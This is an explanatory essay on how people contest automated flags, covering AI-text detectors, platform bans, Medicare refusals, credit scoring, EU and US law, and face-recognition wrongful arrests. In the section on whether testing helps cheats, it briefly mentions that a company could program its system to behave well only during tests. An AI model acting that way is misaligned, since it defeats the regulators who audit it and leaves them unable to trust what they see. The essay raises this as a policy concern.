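Some people don't appeal because they know the flag was right. Others never learn they were flagged, like the writers whose work editors reject without mentioning the flag. Still others learn too late, like the Michigan claimants whose letters went to online accounts they no longer used.

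Banned users often have no account from which to appeal. Some users who wrote to the Oversight Board had opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes customer support. They still couldn't get meaningful help, and Meta closed some of the new accounts because banned users aren't allowed to open them. Cheryl Gilson, who owns a printing business in Massachusetts, has been locked out since 2024, after what she suspects was an attempted hack. She told Boston 25 News that she had tried repeatedly to reach Meta.

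Deadlines also stop some appeals. Appeals Centre Europe only takes disputes about suspensions from the previous six months, so a user who spends that time trying to get an answer from the platform can lose the chance to take the dispute there.

Appealing also takes time and effort, even when it is free. Suppose a user would pay $400 to get her account back but thinks an appeal has only a 5% chance of success. The appeal is worth $20 to her, which may not justify an afternoon of gathering evidence. A company that rejects most appeals within seconds can therefore expect fewer of them, whether or not its flags are accurate.

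A refusal delays care after a hospital stay by five or six days on average, according to KFF, and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital. Sun Knowledge's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms* cites an earlier KFF survey that found many people were confused about their cover and unsure how to appeal. The share of refusals that are appealed varies by insurer, from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, so its doctors may be less likely to challenge its refusals, or may settle disagreements before they become refusals.

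Shame probably also keeps some people silent. O'Connor described the accusation against her as "more than devastating", and to fight it she had to repeat it to strangers. Nobody knows how many people in her position chose not to fight, because reporters hear only from those who overcame their embarrassment.

If people's reasons for not appealing had nothing to do with whether the flag was right, unappealed flags would be wrong about as often as appealed ones. In Medicare Advantage, that would mean about 80% of refusals in 2024 were wrong. If every patient with a good case had appealed, the figure would be 9%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, because having a good case must encourage some people to appeal, but deadlines and confusion stop others who have one.

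### Is there time to hear everyone?

Platforms have good reasons not to give every user a full hearing. Meta removed 23.8 million posts from Facebook in the European Union in the first half of 2025, and almost half of them were spam. Spammers can appeal as easily as anyone else, and reviewing their appeals takes moderators' time away from threats like the ones the journalist received. Restoring every account while its owner appeals would also let real abusers continue their abuse.

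The arithmetic partly supports them. Platforms could not give every complaint a full hearing, but they may be able to have a person look at each one briefly. An hour's hearing for each of the 45.3 million complaints that Maynard counts would take about 50,000 people working full-time for six months. Ten minutes each would still take about 8,400 people, spread across all the platforms. Meta alone has about 5,900 moderators for the European Union, down from 7,700 in March, as it shifts the work to AI, according to Shopifreaks (2026).

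Platforms also say that people abuse the complaints process. In the second half of 2025 they suspended users 1.65 million times for making plainly unfounded complaints, according to Maynard. But YouTube made 1.52 million of those suspensions, while the other platforms together made about 137,000 and decided about 38 million complaints. One suspended user may have filed many complaints, so we can't tell from these figures what share of complaints was abusive. YouTube seems either to have a problem with abuse that the others don't, or to be much quicker to call a complaint unfounded.

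Complaints can also be invalid without being abusive. *Appeals by Reporters*, from Tumblr's owner Automattic, covers people who report other users' posts and then dispute the company's response. Automattic classed 144 of 153 such appeals as invalid because they didn't challenge an earlier decision. Those people may have filled in the wrong form, which a clearer form could prevent.

Scale is a much weaker excuse for not having a person review the most serious accusations. If users had appealed every one of Facebook's 377,837 removals for child exploitation, abuse and nudity, and a person had spent half an hour on each, the work would have taken about 210 full-time staff, less than 4% of Meta's moderators for the European Union. Instagram would add to the total, and the staff would need training and support because much of what they looked at would be real abuse. But many of the people who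 posted it would presumably not appeal, so there would be fewer cases. Meta can reasonably let software handle most complaints about spam and still have a person look at the picture before it permanently bans someone as a child abuser.

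## What a person needs in order to contest a flag

A reviewer looking at a flagged essay or a high fraud score often needs evidence that only the accused person has, such as drafts or payslips. That person can't choose the right evidence without knowing what the accusation is based on. If neither side learns anything new, an appeal will mostly repeat the first decision. Few flags are as easy to clear as one on a family photograph, which a moderator can usually see is innocent without hearing from the person who posted it.

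### Contestation and recourse

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its classifier predicts that she won't repay it. She can accept the decision as valid, pay off her credit card and apply again, which researchers call recourse. Or she can contest the decision by arguing that the bank was wrong about her and should reverse it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines contestation as looking for evidence that could overturn a decision, starting from the possibility that it is mistaken.

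Recourse, which means changing your behaviour to get a different result from the system, is a poor remedy for a false positive. For example, the ghostwriter Sally McGraw gave up em dashes in the hope of looking human. That may get her next piece past a detector, but it can't show that she wrote her earlier work herself.

Freiesleben and colleagues define two kinds of mistake that a person can contest. Let y stand for the truth, so that y = 1 for a student who cheated and y = 0 for one who didn't. A decision is normatively incorrect if it doesn't match y. The university can't observe y, so it relies on measured features of the essay, x, and accuses the student if those features make cheating likely enough:

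accuse if P(y = 1 | x) > τ

The threshold τ is the level of certainty the university has chosen. A decision is epistemically incorrect if it differs from what the threshold rule would give with the true features and probabilities. A badly trained model or a wrong database entry can cause this kind of mistake. But a university can also apply the rule perfectly and accuse an innocent student. If the features make cheating 95% likely, one student in 20 with those features didn't cheat.

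Both definitions hold an institution to its own aims. A university that wants to punish cheats has a reason to drop its case against a student who proves she didn't cheat, even if the dispute would never reach a court. This assumes that the university wants the right answer, but Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that in many disputes the two sides want different things. Australian officials, for example, kept collecting despite legal advice that averaged incomes didn't prove a debt.

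Freiesleben and colleagues give three grounds on which an institution should reverse a decision. The institution may have used wrong information, such as a court judgment against somebody else with the same name. It may have ignored what they call overruling evidence, meaning facts the model never considered, like the time cards that placed Jalil Richardson at work. Or equally good models may give different predictions about the person, which is known as predictive multiplicity.

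An ideal decision-maker who takes extra evidence into account provably makes no more mistakes on average than one who ignores it. Real reviewers can misread evidence, so the proof is a reason to hear from the accused but doesn't guarantee that this will help. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* similarly argues from the law that if the legal test for a disability benefit is medical necessity, applicants must be able to show necessity with facts that the program left out.

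### When equally accurate models disagree

Anyone who trains a classifier makes some choices that have no right answer, such as which random numbers to start from. A bank might train 100 models on the same data, varying only these choices, and find them all equally accurate. If 70 of the models would reject an applicant and 30 would accept her, her rejection depended partly on which model the bank happened to pick.

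The split also puts a minimum on the chance of a mistake. Either the 70 models are wrong about what her features justify or the 30 are. A model picked at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. If a share s of the models flag a person, then:

chance that a randomly picked model is wrong ≥ the smaller of s and 1 − s

The rule doesn't apply if the bank has good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others, or if it recorded the applicant's details incorrectly. Even when all 100 models agree and the minimum falls to zero, they may all be making the same mistake, as seven early text detectors did with 18 of the essays in Liang and colleagues' test.

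Models can disagree for different reasons. The applicant may be a borderline case, with some scores just above the threshold and some just below. Or her scores may range from very low to very high, which suggests that the data contain too little about people like her. In the second case, a bank has especially good reason to review her application by hand.

Disagreement among the models helps her more if she is asking for a review than if she is asking for the loan itself. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. A 30% chance of a mistake is a strong reason to review her case but a weak reason to lend her the money, since most of the models would still refuse.

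### Why an explanation may not help

Institutions often respond to complaints by explaining how the model reached its result. One popular method is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the result, such as "you would have passed if your sentences had varied more in length". A program searches for this change. Counterfactual explanations are easy to produce, most people can understand them, and the institution doesn't have to reveal how the model works.

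Counterfactual explanations are more useful for recourse than for contestation. Suppose the bank tells a rejected applicant that it would have lent to her if she had earned $200 more a year. She may reasonably say that the bank should treat two such similar people alike. If so, the model is wrong about one of them, but its mistake could be approving the richer applicant rather than rejecting her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that, even when a person's intuitions are correct, a conflict between those intuitions and a counterfactual explanation shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near that person's case.

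The error may be in the person's record rather than in the model. Huang and Grote imagine a woman called Aisha whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its record of her debts is out of date. She might discover the mistake if the bank told her that a lower ratio of debt to income would have got her the loan, since she could see that hers was already low enough. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her that it would have approved a smaller mortgage, and she would learn nothing about the record. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask if it was right.

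An error in the labels is harder for her to find. Developers label the examples a model learns from, and sometimes they use a substitute for what they want to predict. Huang and Grote mention models that use people's healthcare costs to represent how much care they need. Such a model would rate someone as healthy if she went without treatment because she couldn't afford it. An accurate explanation of her score would describe her low costs, but she would need to know something about the model's design to see that costs were the wrong measure.

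The institution's rule may also be at fault. A university might punish every student whose essay scores above 50, or treat help with grammar as cheating. The detector may be working as its makers intended, so explaining the detector won't show what is wrong with the rule.

A person may never receive the explanation that would be useful to them, because many counterfactuals are true of the same decision and the institution chooses which to disclose. Suppose an employer's model rejects a Black woman. It might still have rejected her if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but accepted her if she had been a white man. She would have grounds for a complaint only if somebody tested both changes together. With n characteristics that the model shouldn't use, and one alternative for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to test, or 1,023 for ten characteristics.

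Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with a case worker to help them. In another of their examples, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, will suffer from chronic fatigue. Vegan diets can cause iron deficiency, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. A case worker with medical training would see at once why the usual pattern doesn't fit him. Huang and Grote leave open how much institutions should spend on this help.

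### Five ways a challenge fails

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, sets out five points at which a challenge can fail. Better explanations address only the first.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A company rejects an applicant and gives no reason | An explanation |
| Explanation without evidence | A lender blames a short credit history, but the applicant can't check its records | Access to the evidence |
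| Evidence without a forum | A platform says what it removed but takes no appeals | A right of appeal |
| Forum without standards | Reviewers can decide as they please | Published criteria |
| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits a mistake and leaves the record unchanged | A duty to correct it |

To deal with the second failure, Stewart proposes a right to evidence, which would let people verify the information about them, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test how the system responds when they change something. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant called Maria scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and scores 0.71. The employer then has to explain why changing the graduation year raised her score so much.

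Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Claimants won 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they got at least some evidence about the system, but only one of the 11 in which they got none. Those with evidence won about 94% of the time whether the organisation had given them a detailed explanation or none.

These figures probably overstate the value of evidence. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may grant access more readily when a claim looks strong, as Stewart acknowledges. The coding adds to the problem because Stewart counted borderline claimants as having some evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is easier for people with strong cases. Stewart was also the only coder, and another table has 13 resolved cases without evidence, not 11. Fairness is a safer argument for the right,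 since nobody should lose a case for lack of records that the other side holds.

### Due process for automated decisions

Due process in American law requires the government to give people notice and a hearing before it takes away important interests. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argued that automation was weakening both safeguards. Some states' benefits programs kept no record of how they had reached a decision, so officials could not give claimants proper reasons. At the hearing, an official who believed that computers rarely make mistakes might not take a claimant's objections seriously.

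Citron wanted every system to keep an audit trail recording the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted officials to be trained about automation bias and to explain in writing why they had relied on the computer. Written reasons look more promising than training, because having to justify decisions helped the students in the flight experiments, while training doesn't seem to prevent the bias.

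In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extended the argument to predictive scores and wanted regulators to be able to test scoring systems for accuracy and fairness. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for a general right to challenge AI decisions, including those of private companies. They classify possible designs for this right by whether they set fixed rules, such as a deadline for each reply, or a flexible standard, such as a fair chance to respond, and by whether they provide only a procedure or also add substantive rights.

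A flexible standard lets a university decide for itself what is fair to a flagged student, while fixed rules are easier to enforce but may not suit an unusual case. If the university offers only a procedure for contesting the flag, a student can complete every step and still lose because nobody has said what counts as a good reason to clear her.

### A student accused by a detector

These proposals and the failures in earlier cases suggest that a working procedure needs eight elements. The example of a hypothetical student, Leila, shows what each one does. She wrote her history essay herself, but her university's detector gave it a score of 92, and the university treats anything above 80 as suspicious.

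The university should first tell Leila that it used a detector. Otherwise, her tutor could give the essay a low mark without telling her it was flagged, just as an editor could reject a writer's flagged story without mentioning the flag. The notice also has to reach her, unlike the letters Michigan sent to abandoned online accounts.

Leila then needs an accusation specific enough to check. The university should tell her which file it tested, which version of which detector it used, the score and threshold, the passages that raised the score, and the rule it thinks she broke. Without these details, she could only deny the accusation, as with Meta's vague notices about "child exploitation". The details would settle some cases. Leila might see that the university had tested another student's file, or that the suspicious passages were quotations from a chatbot that her essay discusses.

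Leila also needs access to the evidence, so that the university can't rely on a result that nobody outside it can test. She should be able to run other writing through the same version of the detector that flagged her, because its maker may have changed it since. The best piece to test is an essay she wrote in a supervised exam. If the detector flags it, that proves to the university that the detector mistakes her style for a machine's, but a pass would help her little because people write differently under time pressure.

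She mostly can't measure predictive multiplicity herself, because only the detector's maker could retrain it many times and report how often the resulting versions disagreed about her essay. She could try a rival company's detector, but it may be more or less accurate than the university's, so the 30% calculation wouldn't apply. A result of "human" would still be a good reason for a review.

Her own records may help more. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that an accused student could offer drafts, handwritten notes or a version history, a word processor's record of changes to a document. How much a version history proves depends on how many honest students have one and how many cheats can fake one. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, 5% of them machine-written, the detector flagged 450 cheats and 95 honest students. Suppose 60% of the honest students and 10% of the cheats can produce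 a convincing history.

| Flagged students | Honest | Cheated | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a version history | 57 | 45 | 44% |
| Without one | 38 | 405 | 91% |
| All | 95 | 450 | 83% |

A flagged student probably cheated, but one who can produce a version history is more likely than not to be honest. The 38 honest students who don't have one are worse off, because the university now has an extra reason to doubt them. Leila may be one of them if she threw away her notes and wrote in a program that saves only the latest version.

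While the case is open, the university should not punish her. Otherwise she might lose a scholarship or miss her graduation before anyone has heard her side, and she might admit to something she didn't do just to get it over with. Kaminski and Urban study a useful model, American credit card law, which lets a customer withhold payment for a disputed charge while the card company investigates. The university can hold back the essay's mark, since the mark is easy to release later. Platforms have a better case for acting at once when an account may belong to a child abuser, but they can suspend the account without deleting its contents.

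Someone other than Leila's tutor should decide the case, because the tutor may not want to admit a mistake. That person must have the power to reverse the accusation, not just pass on the complaint. The reviewer should read the essay and drafts and talk to Leila before seeing the score, so that it can't influence her judgement. The reviewer could ask why Leila chose a particular source or what she cut from an early draft. A student who wrote the essay will usually have an answer, though a nervous student may do badly and one who cheated but has studied the essay may do well.

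The university should also bear the burden of proof. Otherwise, Leila loses whenever the evidence is inconclusive, and an essay written alone may leave very little evidence. But this helps little unless the standard of proof is also high enough. With the figures in the table, a flag alone makes cheating 83% likely. If the university only has to show that Leila probably cheated, it can punish her on the flag alone, along with the other 37 honest students who have no version history. If it has to be 95% sure, it needs more evidence before it can punish any of the 443 students without a history. Without that evidence, the 38 honest students are protected, but the 405 who cheated also go unpunished.

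No procedure can remove this choice, because the missing evidence may not exist. In practice, the university also doesn't know the percentages, because they depend on how many of its students cheat.

If Leila wins, the university has to correct every record of the flag. Her tutor may have told the department, which may have told the scholarship office, and one of them may mention it in a reference years later. Robert Dillon's mugshot stayed online after prosecutors dropped the charges against him. The university therefore needs a list of everyone who received the accusation. Each of them should delete or correct it and confirm that they have.

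Finally, the university should report the error to the people who run the detector. Citron observed that officials would probably study an airport screening system if it let a terrorist through, but not if it mistook a four-year-old for one. Reports of false positives help correct that imbalance. If the detector flagged Leila's exam essay, its maker learns that it can misjudge writing like hers, and the university should review its cases against other students accused on similar evidence. But if she won only because the university couldn't prove its case, it should record the result as unresolved. Counting all such cases as false positives would overstate the detector's errors, while counting them all as correct flags would hide real ones.

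### What it costs

If each hearing took five hours of staff time at $40 an hour, hearing all 545 flagged students would cost the university $109,000. Stewart gives an encouraging comparison from American credit reports, where consumers file about 8 million disputes a year, equal to about 4% of the people with active credit, and each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle. But correcting a debt on a credit report is much simpler than finding out who wrote an essay.

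A university that can't afford the hearings can flag fewer students. With the stricter threshold described earlier, the detector would flag 350 cheats and about 10 honest students. Hearings would cost $72,000, and far fewer honest students would have to defend themselves. But the university would miss another 100 cheats. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and question whether an institution should automate a decision at all if it can't give people the means to contest it.

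Citron argues that courts overstate the cost of examining software because they consider one case at a time. Paying an expert $50,000 to examine a program looks wasteful in a dispute over $2,000. But if she finds a fault that would have cost 1,000 people $2,000 each, she saves them $2 million, and the programmers have to fix it only once. By contrast, a school that gives every suspended pupil a full hearing has to pay for each hearing.

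Her argument is strongest for programs like Michigan's, whose fixed rules produced the same mistake in thousands of cases. A text detector may have no fault that a programmer can remove. Its maker can improve it, but any threshold low enough to be useful will still flag some honest essays, so the university will have to keep paying for hearings.

### Does it help cheats?

A student who can test a detector can reword a machine-written essay until it passes. Huang and Grote raise a similar worry about models in general, and add that well-off people are usually better placed to exploit what they learn. But most of the procedure wouldn't help anyone cheat, including the rules that Leila's tutor can't decide her appeal and that the scholarship office must delete a false accusation.

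The risk comes mainly from letting people test altered inputs. Stewart would allow this only after a decision against someone, with a limit of 50 tests. For fraud-detection systems, licensed representatives would run the tests. These limits make sense for a bank's private fraud model but would do less for a text detector, because students can already try their essays on several commercial detectors before handing them in.

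Institutions can cheat as well. Stewart warns that a company could program its system to behave well only during tests, as carmakers have done with emissions. Regulators would have to run unannounced tests to catch this.

Faked drafts may be a bigger problem for universities than reworded essays. Once students know that a version history can clear them, more cheats will fake one by retyping a chatbot's work over several evenings. If 40% of cheats could do this instead of 10%, a flagged student with a version history would be 76% likely to have cheated, up from 44%, so an honest student's best evidence would no longer show that she was probably innocent. The university could avoid this by having students write under supervision, but it would then have to give up the long researched essay or find another way to set it.

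## Should the law grant appeals or stop a flag from deciding alone?

A university can choose to give students like Leila a fair hearing, but an institution that gains from treating flags as final has little reason to offer one unless the law requires it. Legislators and courts have tried two approaches. The first gives people rights after a decision, such as an explanation, a human review or a chance to contest the result. The second limits what an institution may do with a flag, for example by forbidding police to arrest someone because of a face match alone.

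The European Union and Britain rely mostly on rights to challenge a decision after it is made. Citron has argued for versions of these rights, as have Kaminski and Urban. They also suit companies that want to automate routine decisions, because the companies can keep doing so as long as they deal with complaints. The ACLU, the Innocence Project and Right on Crime, a conservative group that campaigns on criminal justice, want stricter limits on police use of face matches. In California, trade unions have campaigned for limits on what employers may leave to software.

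### Europe's right to contest a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing credit. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore both limits automated decisions and grants rights to challenge them, but a lender can often use one of the exceptions, which leaves the applicant with only those rights.

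The rule applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by having an employee approve each flag and then saying that a person decided. Amsterdam's Court of Appeal rejected that defence in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their part was more than symbolic.

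In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in Article 22. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. If the court had agreed, the applicant would have had nobody useful to ask about the score, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had reached it. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so a supplier can no longer avoid Article 22 just by leaving the final decision to its customer.

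In February 2025 the same court ruled on what a person may learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of which personal data the agency had used and how, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the agency could explain how different data would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues showed that this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, is a poor guide to whether the decision was wrong.

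The ruling also requires a company that claims a trade secret to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person asking may see. This part is more useful to someone who suspects a mistake, because the company can't simply refuse to answer. Australians who received Robodebt notices had no such way to see how their debts were calculated.

### What the AI Act adds

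The EU's AI Act (2024) adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used by employers, benefits agencies and police. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a system's output too much) and disregard the output. If a system identifies people from a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempted from this requirement if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

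The reviewer imagined earlier wrongly accepted 16% of pairs of strangers. If two such reviewers made independent mistakes, both would accept the same pair of strangers only 2.6% of the time. But a close lookalike may well fool both.

Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main reasons for the decision. It applies when an institution bases a decision on the system's output, even if a human also took part, so it covers many cases that Article 22 misses. But it does not entitle anyone to have the decision reversed.

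Most of these protections will not apply for some time. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on it before those dates.

### Britain and the American states

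Britain has dropped most of Article 22's limit on automated decisions but kept people's rights to challenge them. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions unless it uses especially sensitive data, such as health records. It must still tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act counts a decision as automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it. The involvement of Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, would presumably not count as meaningful.

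The United States has no general federal right to human review, so people's rights depend on their state. Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, lets people question the result of profiling, learn the reason for it and see the data behind it. If the data were wrong, they can have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will require businesses either to let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, or to let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Colorado's 2024 law would have granted an appeal with human review, but the state postponed the law and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027.

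The Californian rules also count a decision as human only if the person making it knows how to interpret the system's output, considers it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The experiments on reviewers suggest similar conditions. But these state laws bind businesses, so they don't help someone the police wrongly arrest.

### Huq's objection

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people should have no general right to have a human decide their case. He considers four possible justifications for such a right and rejects all four.

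Huq considers four arguments for a right to a human decision. The first is accuracy, but a machine is often more accurate than the official it replaces. The second is that people have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and in hearing the reasons. Huq replies that people can also take part in a process that involves a machine, and that human officials often can't give the real reasons for their decisions. The third is that a machine treats people as members of a group, but officials also generalise from past cases. The fourth is that machine decisions harm people other than the one being judged, which may justify regulating a particular system but not giving everybody a right to a human decision. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the people it gives a 70% risk, for example,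 turn out to have the predicted property.

The evidence on reviewers supports much of his case. The passport staff in White and colleagues' study chose correctly less than half the time, so a right to have one of them decide would have been worth little. His objection is strongest against laws that require a human to be present but set no requirements for what that person knows or does.

Calibration, however, describes a group of people and can't correct a mistake about one of them. In the earlier example, an essay detector that gave each flagged student an 83% chance of having cheated would be perfectly calibrated, but it would still accuse 95 honest students along with the 450 who cheated. The honest students need someone to look at evidence the detector never had. A right to present that evidence is compatible with most of what Huq says, because it doesn't assume people judge better than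 machines when both have the same information.

### Limits on what a flag may do

The best-known American limit comes from Robert Williams's lawsuit over his wrongful arrest by Detroit police in 2020. Under a 2024 settlement, as Eurasia Review describes it, detectives may not hold a line-up based only on a face match. They also may not seek an arrest warrant based on a match and the line-up that followed. They must document independent, reliable evidence and have a supervisor review the case. The city also paid Williams $300,000, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

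Indiana has put a similar rule about warrants into a statute, according to Yu and Wessler. Unlike a settlement, a statute covers every police force in the state and doesn't lapse after a few years. Maryland, where police obtained the warrants for Kimberlee Williams, passed a law in 2024 that requires police to back up a face match with independently obtained evidence to establish probable cause, the level of suspicion American police need for an arrest or a search. Right on Crime reports that two Florida bills in 2026 would have required police to have a reason to suspect somebody, independent of the match, before putting him in a line-up, but neither bill got a hearing.

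The EU has a similar limit on live face recognition. Article 5 of the AI Act mostly forbids police to use it in public places. Where police have permission, they may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output, according to Eurasia Review. Western Australia's police policy also gives officers no power to arrest someone on a live alert alone.

California applied the same idea to work in September 2026, when it banned employers from firing people on the decision of AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in October 2025. The new law most helps workers like the Uber drivers, who lose their income because of a fraud flag. But it has the same weakness as Article 22, because an employer can comply by having a manager approve a list of names. Detroit's rule is harder to evade because it requires a certain kind of evidence, and a supervisor can check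 whether the file contains any.

More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using face recognition, according to Yu and Wessler. A ban prevents false matches, but it also prevents correct ones, which the Home Office would say include matches to rapists and burglars. Police can also get round a ban easily. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which both had bans, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* reports that police in Middleburg Heights, a Cleveland suburb of 15,000 people, ran 1,377 searches in 2025, some of them for outside agencies that they will not name.

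Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, favours regulating face recognition through special warrants. Requiring a judge's permission would reduce the number of searches and therefore the number of false matches. It would not stop a detective from trusting the result of a search that a judge had allowed.

### The detective and the Magic 8 Ball

In November 2026 a federal judge considered whether the US Constitution already contains a limit like Detroit's. On 30 August 2024 a man had tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran the bank's security image through face recognition software, which returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile in another name. According to a detailed account of the judge's opinion by the legal news site Diario Judicial, Osorio and the man at the bank were alike only in that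 both were black and had facial hair. Kilmer swore in his complaint that he had found the photograph using "investigative tools" and that the two men matched, but he didn't mention face recognition.

Police in Florida arrested Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and he spent 15 days in custody before getting bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2025 because he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) dates the arrest to 2024, the year of the attempted fraud, but the chronology in the opinion, as Diario Judicial reports it, gives 9 January 2025.

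Osorio sued Kilmer, who asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to decide the case on the written claims, before either side had produced evidence. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's version of the facts is true. Meredith held that, if Osorio's account is right, the arrest was unconstitutional, because the Fourth Amendment forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He didn't decide whether Kilmer had misled anybody.

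A warrant usually protects an officer from a claim of false arrest. It doesn't if the officer obtained it with statements that he knew were false or misleading, or that he made with reckless disregard for the truth, and the rest of his statement would not have justified it. Meredith set aside the reference to investigative tools and the claim that the photographs matched. The rest of the statement described the crime but contained nothing that connected Osorio with it.

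Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. He pointed out that Osorio had cited no earlier case about relying only on face recognition. Meredith answered that earlier decisions had established that police may not base probable cause on unreliable evidence or obtain arrests with recklessly false statements. Kilmer's department also had a written policy that a face match can't establish probable cause without further investigation.

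Meredith added that the case was obvious enough to need no precedent. He imagined a detective who walks down the street asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by robbed a bank. The detective then tells a court that he identified the robber with "investigative tools". Face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, Meredith conceded, but any reasonable officer would know not to trust either without question. Kilmer had relied on a case in which an officer failed to verify an FBI file, but Meredith thought that was materially different from doing nothing to check an AI's work.

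The comparison is unfair because the software's answers aren't random, but it shows what was wrong with the sworn statement. A judge who reads "investigative tools" can't tell a good method from a useless one. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and may still get immunity if the evidence shows that he did more than Osorio alleges. The ruling comes from a federal trial court, so other judges can disagree with it.

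### The evidence from a Cleveland apartment

A murder case in Cleveland raises the same issue, though the suspect may well be guilty. In February 2024 a street camera recorded a man shooting Blake Story, but the picture didn't show the killer's face clearly enough for facial recognition. Six days later detectives watching live cameras saw a man with similar clothes, build, hair and walk leave a building near the scene and go to a shop. They sent images from the shop to a regional police intelligence centre, which used Clearview AI, a search engine for faces in photographs from the internet. Clearview returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert.

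The detective then applied for a warrant to search Tolbert's apartment. He told the judge that police had "received an identification" from the centre. He didn't mention the software, the photographs of other people, or the disclaimer that the results were only leads and should not be used in a court filing. Police searched the apartment and found a gun and a tracksuit.

In January 2025 Judge Richard McMonagle excluded all the evidence from the search. He compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which isn't enough for a warrant, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. An appeals court reversed his order that September but didn't rule that the search was lawful. Judge Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, explained that McMonagle had skipped two steps required by *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court case.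 McMonagle had to decide whether the detective had made false statements knowingly or recklessly, and then whether the rest of the application justified the search without those statements.

McMonagle also had to consider whether the detective had presented his own inference as a fact. Under Ohio law, a judge who issues a warrant must have the chance to test any significant inference behind it. An inference is more significant if it matters more to the judge's decision or if the reasoning behind it is more complicated. The step from "this man resembles Tolbert, according to software" to "police received an identification" looks significant on both counts, but the appeals court left that for McMonagle to decide.

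The trial court seems to have excluded the evidence a second time. After the appeal, it asked both sides to propose findings, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). Kessler, Gilbert and Levenson's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (April 2026) defended the exclusion in a new appeal by the prosecution, which would have had no reason to appeal if it had won. News 5 Cleveland reported in June that Tolbert was still fighting the murder charge.

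### Telling the defendant about the match

Tolbert could challenge the warrant only because a prosecutor eventually told his lawyers about the face recognition search. But a 2024 Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 criminal cases in 15 states, cited by Kessler and colleagues, found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants that police had used face recognition. A limit on what police may do with a match is hard to enforce if nobody outside the police knows about the match.

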